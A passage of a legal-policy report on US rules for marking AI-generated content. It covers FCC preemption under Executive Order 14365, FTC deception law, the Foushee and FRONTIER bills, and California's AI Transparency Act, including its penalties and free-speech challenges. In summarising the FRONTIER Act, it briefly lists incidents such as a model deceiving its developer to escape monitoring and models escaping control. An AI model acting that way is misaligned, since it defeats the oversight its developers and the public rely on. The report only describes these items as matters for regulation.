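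- Congress must be "unmistakably clear" when it means to upset the usual balance between federal and state power, and it has never mentioned AI in this context.

The first argument is the strongest because it does not depend on what any particular state law does, so it would hold even if a state's AI rules were badly drafted and expensive to follow.

The laws that the attorneys general wanted to protect included rules on deepfakes and rules requiring companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI. Paragraph 53 was therefore broad enough to threaten state labelling laws, even though the FCC did not mention them. The wired-network inquiry that contains paragraph 53 was mainly about permits and fees. The August 2026 agenda has no entry for that inquiry, though it lists a proposed rule on state and local barriers to wireless networks.

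### Section 6 of the executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, six days before the attorneys general filed their reply. The Federal Register published it as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 6 directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override "conflicting" state laws. The chairman must consult the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who was then the investor David Sacks.

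The instruction only requires Carr to start a process, which may end with no standard. An executive order cannot give an agency power that Congress withheld, and section 9 of this one requires agencies to carry it out consistently with existing law. Trump also did not specify any of the standard's content, including which developers would report, to whom, about what, and with what penalty for lying.

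The standard would cover reports about models, not marks on their output. A company might have to describe its safety tests or disclose serious incidents, for example, but these reports would not help an inspector check whether a watermark survives a screenshot.

Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, expects the "conflicting" laws to be those on frontier models, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A leaked draft of the order criticised SB 53 by name, but the final version does not. Bullock thinks this change makes it probable, rather than virtually certain, that the administration will target SB 53.

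Another part of the order could still put pressure on state labelling laws. Section 4 requires the Secretary of Commerce to publish a review of state AI laws that identifies "onerous" ones, including any that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A mandatory label is a compelled disclosure, so Commerce could list a labelling law and refer it to a Justice Department task force that Trump created to sue states over AI laws. Any resulting lawsuit would be about free speech and would not involve the FCC.

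### A deadline that depends on another department

Trump's order gave Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish its review, and the FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce has published. If Commerce had published on time, the FCC would have had until 9 June. FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025) instead gives the FCC 90 days from the signing of the order.

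Commerce missed the deadline for its review. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the department had neither completed nor announced it, and that the FCC had not responded to a request for comment.

The FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding since. The August agenda has no entry for it. The commissioners' meeting on 30 September dealt with satellites, robocall consent and environmental reviews, according to the October edition of National Law Review's *FCC Download* (2026), a digest of the agency's decisions. The 29 October meeting dealt with drones, spectrum auctions and test laboratories, and the November edition lists no model-reporting standard among the items planned for 19 November. For December, *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026) mentions foreign satellite companies and limits on owning local radio and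 television stations.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026) reviews a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws. It covers the executive order, a White House proposal for legislation and a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, which Trump had also given a task in the order. It does not mention any FCC proceeding. If Commerce still has not published its review, the FCC has not yet missed its deadline.

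Congress may legislate on the subject before the FCC acts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An FCC standard on models would presumably cover similar areas. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January 2027.

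### Whether the FCC could do it

Carr has given few legal details. At a Senate hearing in December 2025, he said the FCC would open a proceeding and was "open-minded" about the result. In January 2026, he told a technology conference that startups cannot hire 50 lawyers to deploy a product. Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026) reports that he compared the planned work on AI transparency with the light regulation of the early internet. This is an argument for one national rule, and many people who doubt the FCC's powers accept it.

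Lawrence Spiwak, for example, strongly supports overriding state AI laws, but Bullock quotes his conclusion that bending the Communications Act to do so is "a Quixotic exercise in futility". TechFreedom, another supporter, agrees, as does Public Knowledge. When supporters of a policy say the FCC cannot lawfully carry it out, their view deserves more weight than the same claim from the states whose laws are at risk.

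Opponents of the policy question its legal basis. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the agencies can abolish state AI laws without Congress. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, told the Senate hearing that the FCC's authority was very dubious and that without a comprehensive federal framework there was "nothing for the FCC to preempt".

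Gomez's remark points to a difficulty for Carr. To override state rules on AI models, the FCC would first have to claim the power to regulate them. The ancillary authority test makes that claim hard to defend in court. If the FCC did win, a later commission could use the same power to impose much heavier rules on developers, so an administration that wants less AI regulation has good reason to hesitate before claiming it.

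The word "conflicting" creates another problem. In *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, TechFreedom's associate counsel (Jung, 2026) explains that federal law can displace state law expressly, by occupying a whole field, or because nobody can obey both. A developer can usually file both a federal report and a California one. Unless the FCC could show that state reporting frustrated its own scheme, it would have to say expressly that its standard replaced the state ones, and it would need authority from Congress to do so.

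### Data centres

The FCC came closest to regulating data centres in 2026 with a proposal about Chinese telephone companies. Section 214 of the Communications Act requires carriers to get the FCC's approval before operating an interstate line, and since 1999 the agency has approved domestic carriers automatically. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), adopted on 30 April, proposed to end automatic approval for companies on the Covered List, a register of equipment and services that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk.

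A second part of the proposal would forbid other carriers to connect with those companies. According to *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the ban would extend to data centres and to the exchange points where networks meet. The Straits Times' *US considers new crackdown on Chinese telecom companies* reported that China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom could lose the right to operate data centres in the United States. This was still only under consideration at the end of October, according to the same newspaper's *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access*.

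On 29 October the FCC adopted new rules for carriers that provide international service. The carriers must now report their owners, cross-border facilities and outside service providers, and follow basic cybersecurity practices, according to Legal 500's *Unpacking The FCC’s International Section 214 Overhaul* (2026). These duties concern the security of telephone and data networks and give the FCC no information about the AI models that customers train or run.

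The connection ban would work like the robocall database, where other carriers enforce the FCC's decision by refusing traffic. It could be a severe penalty for a data centre whose customers reach it over the public network. But the ban would depend on who owns the data centre or the carrier, not on what the computers are doing. It would not cover an American developer's data centre, and it probably would not cover a Chinese AI company that rented servers from an American cloud provider.

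## The Federal Trade Commission and the Commerce Department as alternatives

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law across most of the economy, so unlike the FCC, it would not have to show that an AI developer is in the communications business. The Commerce Department has no general power over AI developers, but it employs the government's specialists in measuring and testing AI systems. Members of Congress have proposed new powers for both agencies. One bill would have required companies to mark their output, but its sponsors have since moved ahead with a version without that requirement.

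### When a false claim about marks breaks the law

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The law firm Reed Smith outlines the test for deception in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. A company deceives consumers if its conduct meets three conditions:

1. The company makes a representation, leaves something out, or engages in some other practice. A representation can be implied.
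2. This is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Suppose a company advertises that every picture from its generator carries a watermark that survives a screenshot. A newspaper might choose the product for that reason. If screenshots regularly destroy the watermark, or if the company leaves it off pictures it sells through a separate channel, the advertisement meets all three conditions.

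The FTC has already brought a similar case over the detection of AI output. Workado sold a tool for spotting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. When the FTC announced a settlement in 2025, its head of consumer protection said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint alleged that Workado claimed to have trained the tool on material including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the model could effectively classify only academic writing. According to the FTC, the final order bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of any AI detection product unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence.

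The demand for evidence would help the FTC check claims about watermarks, because an unmarked picture of unknown origin proves very little. In a section 5 case, the FTC can start from the advertisement and ask for the tests behind it. A company that never ran any tests can be held liable even if its watermark works.

The FTC could also use section 5 to enforce voluntary promises. If an American company advertised its compliance with the European Commission's Code of Practice but left its output unmarked, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. It has brought many similar cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow transatlantic privacy agreements.

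### Why section 5 does not require marks

A company that never mentions watermarks makes no claim about them that could be false. The FTC could still argue that the omission is misleading, because its policy statement on deception covers leaving out information that people need to avoid being misled by a claim or a sale.

In a 1980s case about International Harvester tractors that could spray out hot fuel, the FTC refused to treat a "pure omission" as deceptive, because deception would then have almost no limits (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). It instead held that the company's silence about the danger was unfair because of the injuries.

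Unfairness would be hard to prove against a provider that leaves out watermarks. The FTC has to show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. An unmarked picture seldom hurts anyone until a user passes it off as a photograph, and the person it fools is usually not the provider's customer. Moriarty also thinks Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is sceptical of injuries that nobody can measure.

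Section 18 of the FTC Act lets the FTC write rules against specific deceptive or unfair practices, but it would first have to show that selling unmarked output is such a practice and is widespread. So existing law punishes a company for omitting a watermark only if the company promised one. A cautious legal department could reasonably conclude that the company should say less about its watermarks.

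### The bill that would have created a duty

Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, reintroduced the *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026) in the House in April, with one Democratic and one Republican co-sponsor. The bill would have given the FTC an explicit instruction from Congress, which the FCC lacked when it adopted the broadcast flag.

Anyone offering the public a generative AI application would have four duties covering images, video and audio:

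- Put a machine-readable disclosure of the content's AI origin into the content itself. People need not be able to see or hear it.
- Take reasonable measures to stop others from removing it.
- Help large platforms find and read it.
- Let users add tamper-evident metadata giving the application, the model and its version, the time, and the part of the content that AI made.

Platforms would have to show users the disclosure's information and could not remove it. These rules would apply to websites and apps with at least $50 million in annual revenue, or with 25 million monthly users in at least three of the previous twelve months. These provisions would address the platform failures that Rijsbosch and colleagues found.

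The bill divides the work between two agencies. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, would set up task forces within 90 days, with members from AI companies, platforms, news organisations, universities and civil society. The task forces would have another 270 days to recommend standards for watermarks and metadata. The FTC would then consult them and write binding rules within two years of enactment. Companies would have to comply 90 days after the rules took effect, so the public might wait more than two years for labelling to become mandatory.

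A company could also comply by following industry guidelines that the FTC had approved, and the agency would have 180 days to decide on each request for approval. This would suit firms that already use C2PA metadata. S&P Global (2026) lists Adobe, a founder of C2PA, among the bill's supporters, along with the Authors Guild and the engineers' association IEEE-USA.

For text, the bill provides only for guidelines and does not require marking. It does not require providers to offer a public detector, so outside researchers might have no way to check compliance unless the FTC's rules required one. Ordinary users have no duties under the bill, so someone who removed a watermark before posting a picture would not break the law. The bill also probably does not cover developers that only publish a model's weights, because the duty falls on whoever makes an application available.

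The April bill went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees the FTC. Less than a month later, on 19 May, its sponsors introduced a shorter bill with the same title, *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8893. It kept the NIST task forces but dropped the duty to mark output and the FTC's enforcement role, and it went only to the Science Committee, which oversees NIST.

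Foushee then weakened it again with the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8893* (2026), which makes the task forces optional, bars NIST from moving money from its other programmes to pay for them, and ends the whole section at the end of 2032. NIST would still have to support research on detecting AI content and tracing its origin. According to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, members approved this version 35–0 after Zoe Lofgren withdrew a proposal for a pilot programme on standards for disclosure to users.

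The vote therefore shows unanimous support for research into marking, and says little about how many members would vote to require it.

### Does a watermark "alter" a truthful output?

The FTC may also end up opposing state labelling laws. Executive Order 14365 told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". A watermark alters the output by changing pixels or the choice of words. If the order's phrase covers such changes, the FTC could argue that federal law overrides state watermark mandates.

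The FTC responded on 1 July, almost four months after the order's deadline, with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC argues that because AI companies market their products as tools that give the best answer they can, a company deceives its users if it steers answers towards some other aim without clearly disclosing this. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) that the policy does not target ordinary mistakes.

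The FTC argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers conflicts with section 5 and is therefore preempted. The FTC (2026) cited Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example when it announced the proposal. Colorado had already replaced that law, which required measures against algorithmic discrimination and did not cover watermarks.

Even if courts accepted this theory, it would not cover an ordinary watermark law. A mark that truthfully identifies a picture as AI-made does not change what the picture shows, and it makes deception less likely. The FTC's own remedy for a hidden aim is disclosure, and a company can usually obey both a state marking law and section 5.

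Two cases are harder. The first is a text watermark, which influences the words a model chooses and so might make some answers slightly worse. A company that advertised the best possible answers without disclosing this effect could be deceiving its users under the FTC's theory. It could solve the problem by announcing the watermark, as Anthropic did for Claude. The second is a badly drafted labelling law. If a state made a photographer label a real photograph "AI-generated" because software had sharpened the background, the label could mislead people, and the FTC could plausibly argue that the state was requiring deception.

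Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the proposal in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), arguing that a policy statement does not have the force of law and cannot override a state statute, and that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. This seems right. The FTC can announce how it reads section 5, but courts decide whether a state law conflicts with it, and after *Loper Bright* they do not have to defer to the agency.

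The three groups also object on free-speech grounds, comparing the proposal to a federal agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer about their ideology. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, complains that the FTC treats removing bias from an AI system as deceiving consumers. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, is more sympathetic. He agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions should know when a system pursues aims they would not expect, but he thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual analysis.

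The free-speech objection also applies to labelling rules, because requiring a visible label compels a company to speak. Courts are more tolerant when the government requires "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a product. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think that rules requiring companies to disclose a model's training sources or standing instructions might pass, but that a forced confession of ideology would not. The label "AI made this image" looks much more like a factual disclosure. The three groups warn, though, that the law is unsettled and that courts may apply a stricter test when a rule burdens expression itself. A requirement to change a model's wording is more likely to face that test than a requirement to attach metadata.

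Moriarty points out that the FTC's broad view of implied promises could also support stronger regulation, since it would cover whatever users reasonably expect of an AI product. If most large providers mark their images and the public comes to rely on the marks, the FTC could argue that a generator that doesn't mark its images needs a disclaimer. Nobody has tested this argument, and the current commission has shown no interest in it. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still describing the policy statement as a draft.

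### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal for the Commerce Department is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint. The Under Secretary would write the rules, receive reports and license auditors.

The duties depend on a company's size. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

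Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Under Secretary about any critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

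Large developers would have to register every year, naming their main owners and a contact person, before they could develop or run a frontier model. They would also publish their safety procedures and pay an outside auditor to check whether they follow them.

The very large developers would face a more demanding review from an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Under Secretary. It would assess whether the company's safeguards are adequate, not only whether the company keeps its own promises. It would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have to give the auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence.

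The company being audited still pays the auditor, a familiar weakness of financial auditing. The bill also protects licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, so the main check on them is the threat of losing their licence.

None of this concerns marks on output. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A missing watermark is outside that definition. The closest provision requires the report on each new model to list the kinds of output the model produces. A developer would have to state that its model makes video, but not whether it marks the video.

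State watermark laws would also survive, because the bill overrides state duties on developers only where they concern catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan identifies the bill's targets as the frontier safety statutes of California, New York and Illinois.

Congress could also have the auditors check marking. An auditor with access to a company's systems could check whether every product passes through the watermarking step, which outsiders cannot learn by sampling outputs. But the Act's threshold would leave out many of the relevant companies, because an image generator usually needs far less training compute than a frontier language model.

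Any bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Members would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and both versions of Foushee's bill in a House under Democratic control. A new frontier bill might instead follow Trahan's November outline. Foushee could try again with the April text in the Energy and Commerce Committee, which her party would control, but the Republican president could still veto it.

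### Which agency could enforce a marking rule

The FTC is much closer than the Commerce Department to having the legal power to enforce a marking rule. It can already act against false claims by nearly any AI company, and Foushee's April bill would need to add only the duty to mark. NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary standards. To enforce a marking rule itself, the department would need both the duty and an enforcement system. Even the FRONTIER Act leaves lawsuits to the Attorney General and to state attorneys general who opt in.

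The Commerce Department has a stronger technical staff than the FTC. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST and called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests advanced models. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 to approve the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill on CAISI's work. Members added the task of studying AI systems that do AI research on their own. Obernolte withdrew two amendments that would have raised the centre's authorised funding to $100 million and let it hire enough technical experts for its mission. The FTC employs mainly lawyers and economists, so it would probably need CAISI or outside specialists to measure how often a watermark fails.

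The FTC has better access to companies' internal records than CAISI does. CAISI's predecessor first gained access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic through voluntary agreements in 2024, whereas the FTC can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce the demand. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency had sought records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Those investigations concern possible violations of consumer protection law, not watermarks.

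In a watermark case, the same kind of demand could produce the company's robustness tests, a list of products that skip the marking step, and emails about why they skip it. The FTC can ask some of these questions without suspecting a violation, because Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file reports on their practices. In September 2025 it used that power to question seven companies about AI chatbots that act as companions.

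A company that breaks section 5 for the first time normally receives an FTC order to stop, without a fine, as Workado did. If it violates that order, it can owe more than $50,000 per violation. The April bill would treat a breach of the marking duty like a breach of an FTC rule, so a company could face penalties for a first offence. If a court counted each unmarked image as a violation, the total could be very large, although judges must consider the company's culpability and ability to pay.

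The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that defied the order could owe $10 million a day. Willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Under the current text, the Secretary could not use any of these powers against a company for failing to watermark its pictures.

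## California's AI Transparency Act

California already has the kind of marking duty that Congress is still debating. The AI Transparency Act began in 2024 as SB 942, a bill by state senator Josh Becker, and since 2 August 2026 it has required providers to put a hidden mark in AI-made images, audio and video. AB 853 had postponed the start from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote the providers' duties with immediate effect, and AB 2713, which rewrote the platforms' duties. Summaries of the Act written in summer 2026 are therefore wrong on several important points.

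### Which companies must mark their output

The original Act covered only generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold. In the text published by the non-profit newsroom CalMatters (2026), a covered provider is any person that "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. The Act sets no minimum revenue and applies wherever the provider is located. It therefore covers OpenAI and Google, as well as a student in Toronto who puts a small image generator on a public website.

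There is a good reason for the change. *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes websites and apps that turn ordinary photographs of schoolgirls into fake nudes. Such a service may have well under a million users, and its operator is unlikely to add marks voluntarily. But the enforcer no longer has a short list of large companies to monitor, and many of the newly covered developers have probably never heard of the Act.

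The Act's marking duty applies only to images, video, audio and combinations of them, although its definition of a generative AI system includes systems that generate text. California therefore does not require the text watermark that Anthropic puts in Claude's output.

The Act also exempts video games without user-generated content and, until 2029, systems that work mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities.

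### What the hidden mark must contain

The Act's term for the hidden mark is a latent disclosure. It must convey five facts, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

To the extent technically feasible, the mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", work with the provider's own checking tool, and follow or interoperate with widely recognised industry standards.

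C2PA metadata can easily hold the five facts but is too easy to remove. A watermark is practical because the Act allows a link, so the watermark could carry only a short identifier that leads to a page with the rest. A provider that used metadata alone would have to argue that nothing sturdier was feasible, which is hard to do when competitors already use watermarks.

SB 1000 extended the marking duty to real photographs that AI has altered. It exempts minor changes such as cropping, resizing, sharpening or adjusting the colour, so lightly retouched photographs are not mislabelled.

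### The visible label that California dropped

From 2 August to 30 September 2026, providers also had to offer users the option of a visible label. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* gives the earlier wording, which required the label to be clear, conspicuous and, where feasible, extraordinarily difficult to remove. Users could decline the label, so someone planning to deceive people would have declined it.

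SB 1000 deleted this duty. According to the committee analysis, Becker argued that visible labels lead people to treat everything unlabelled as authentic and everything labelled as suspect, and that either conclusion may be wrong. The legislature added that visible and hidden marks damage trust when they contradict each other.

These concerns are reasonable, but as a result a viewer cannot tell that a picture carries a mark until software reads it. The Act requires each provider to supply a tool that reads marks and, from 2027, requires large platforms to display the information.

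### The verification tool as a source of evidence

Each provider must offer a free, public "disclosure verification tool". Users must be able to upload a file or give a link, and to call the tool from other software. The tool shows whether the provider's system made or altered the content, along with any provenance data it finds that does not identify a user. A small company can send users to a compliant tool run by someone else.

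This is the most useful part of the Act for an enforcer, because it allows blind tests of a provider's marks. California requires this access by statute, whereas under the European Commission's Code only companies that choose to sign it provide similar access.

The tool is less helpful with a picture of unknown origin, because each provider has to recognise only its own output. Someone who wants to know whether any AI made the picture may have to try many tools, and without the user threshold there could be a great many. Providers may also set reasonable limits on access to protect their systems or prevent misuse. A company could invoke this exception against a researcher who submits thousands of edited files, since an attacker trying to defeat the watermark would do the same.

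### When a licensee turns the mark off

Many companies license an image generator from another firm and build it into their own products. The original Act required the provider to include a term in the licence contract obliging licensees to keep the marking capability. A provider that learned a licensee had disabled marking had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' August 2026 guide, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*.

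SB 1000 requires the provider, within 72 hours of discovering the change, to either terminate the licence or notify the licensee that it is breaking the law. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system, and to report which it did. If no report arrives, or the licensee reports that it did neither, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General.

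The Attorney General may learn about unmarked output from a company with inside knowledge, which outside sampling rarely provides. But the duty to report starts only when the provider knows what an "identifiable" licensee has done, and SB 1000 expressly relieves providers of any duty to monitor, so a provider that never checks its licensees may have nothing to report. The "identifiable" requirement also limits the duty for open-weight models, because their developers often do not know who has downloaded them.

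### Platforms, download sites and cameras

The duties for large platforms begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. Under AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), a platform must check the content it distributes for provenance data, tell users when that data identifies the content as AI-made or captured by a camera, and let them inspect the details. It may not knowingly strip the data, including when someone downloads the file.

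AB 2713 added the reference to downloads, which addresses the loss of signals that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in September.

However, platforms can ignore data that does not comply or interoperate with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA metadata should meet this standard, but a company's private watermark may not unless a standards body adopts a specification for it. If a screenshot has removed the metadata and left only such a watermark, the platform might have no duty to read it.

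Also from January 2027, websites that let Californians download the code or weights of generative systems may not knowingly offer systems that do not place the required marks. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) also requires recording devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028, including cameras, phones and voice recorders, to embed the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time in what they record by default. Users can choose to leave this information out.

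The committee analysis describes the overall plan as labelling AI content "fake", labelling much genuine content "real", and displaying both labels online. If the plan works, the absence of a label will eventually be informative, but this will take years because people will keep using cameras they bought before 2028.

### Who can sue, and for how much

The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation and recover legal costs if they win. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act. Because local lawyers can also sue, a breach is less likely to be ignored when one office is busy. San Francisco's city attorney has already used other laws to sue operators of websites that produce fake nudes.

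Each day that a provider, large platform or camera maker is in violation counts as a separate violation. If a software update breaks a provider's marking step and its generator produces 10,000 unmarked images a day for 30 days, the penalty depends on whether violations are counted by day, for a total of 30, or by image, for a total of 300,000.

| Reading | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One violation per day | 30 × $5,000 | $150,000 |
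| One per day for each duty broken, counting both the mark and the tool that can no longer recognise the images | 30 × 2 × $5,000 | $300,000 |
| One per unmarked image | 300,000 × $5,000 | $1.5 billion |

The first reading fits the text best, because the daily rule refers to a provider being in violation "of this chapter", which suggests one count per day however many duties the provider breaks. A prosecutor could argue that the duty applies to "any" image, so every unmarked image is a separate breach and the daily rule adds to the count. But the daily rule would then have very little effect in marking cases, and a court would probably find a $1.5 billion fine for a month-long bug unconstitutionally excessive.

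On the first reading, the penalty does not grow with the harm. A provider owes the same for one unmarked image a day as for 10,000, and a full year of violations costs $1.825 million. A frontier developer would care more about bad publicity than about that sum. Oddly, a company that falsely presents its generator as assistive technology owes $50,000 a day, ten times the penalty for leaving out the mark.

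The plaintiff must also prove the number of days. An investigator who sampled the generator on three of the 30 days has direct evidence for $15,000 in penalties. To prove the rest, the prosecutor would need the company's logs, which the Act does not require the company to hand over. The Attorney General could seek them with an investigative subpoena, and any plaintiff could demand them once a suit was under way. A prosecutor could also seek a court order making the company resume marking under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices generally.

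Nobody appears to have sued to enforce the Act or to strike it down. SB 1000 would end any earlier suit over conduct that the amended Act allows, such as failing to offer a visible label. The Attorney General is willing to sue a frontier developer, though. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit on 15 November alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. That case concerns cybersecurity incidents, not the marking of AI output.

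### Does a compelled mark violate free speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. American courts use three main tests for compelled disclosures, and the choice of test often decides the case.

Strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a state to satisfy, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and the state usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny, the normal test for restrictions on commercial speech, requires a substantial interest that the rule directly advances without restricting much more speech than necessary. The most lenient test applies to required disclosures of factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own services. It comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and must not impose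 an undue burden.

California has lost several cases of this kind. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against its requirement that licensed pregnancy centres post a notice about state-funded services including abortion, partly because the notice did not concern the centres' own services and dealt with a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the state probably could not make social networks report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A federal judge later struck down a 2024 law against deceptive election deepfakes, in a case brought by the creator of a parody video that used a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. The law required parody to carry a disclaimer in text so large that it would have filled his screen.

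The closest pending case concerns AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block the law. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused an injunction, holding that the law probably compels only commercial speech. Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning that the summaries, though not advertisements, help members of the public decide whether to use a model or rely on information it produces.

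The company appealed and wants strict scrutiny. Bernal applied the intermediate test, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, while California argues for the lenient one. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of the company's case at the hearing on 18 November and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. A broad ruling for the company would also endanger the marking duty. The company also argues that the law exposes trade secrets and is too vague. A ruling on either ground would matter much less for the marking duty, since a provider's name and the date of a picture are hardly secrets.

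The case for the marking duty under *Zauderer* is strong, because whether a particular system generated a file is a fact about the provider's own product, not a matter of political opinion. The mark is also invisible, so it takes no space away from the user's message. Deleting the visible label removed the part of the Act most open to a free-speech challenge. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, is challenging another Californian law, which requires mental health warnings on social media, arguing that it forces companies to act as the government's "mouthpiece". Those warnings concern harms whose extent is disputed, whereas nobody can reasonably dispute that an image came from an image generator when it did.

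The first of three serious arguments on the other side is that the mark is not really commercial speech. It stays on a user's cartoon or campaign video when strangers who will never buy the generator see it, so the state is attaching a message to somebody else's expression. Bernal's point about people who rely on a model's output partly answers this, but he was discussing training data.

A challenger could also argue that the state has made anonymous political speech traceable. The mark need not name the user, and the verification tool must not reveal personal information without consent. But a provider that logs which account produced each identifier could link a satirical picture to its creator, and a court could order it to do so. The Act would be less open to this challenge if it prohibited providers from keeping that link longer than they need it.

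The third argument is that the mark does too little to justify requiring it. People determined to deceive can use a generator that does not comply, and many viewers will never check for a mark. This argument would matter more under the intermediate test, which requires the rule to advance the state's interest directly. California could answer that most people do not strip marks on purpose, and that platforms will soon have to display what they find.

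The platform duties are easier to challenge in court than the provider duties, because a platform has to display information about content that other people made. A platform could also invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability as publishers of users' content. In 2025 a judge relied on that law to strike down a California requirement that platforms remove or label election deepfakes. AB 2713 should be easier to defend than that requirement, because it does not require a platform to remove anything or to judge whether content is deceptive.

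### Interstate commerce

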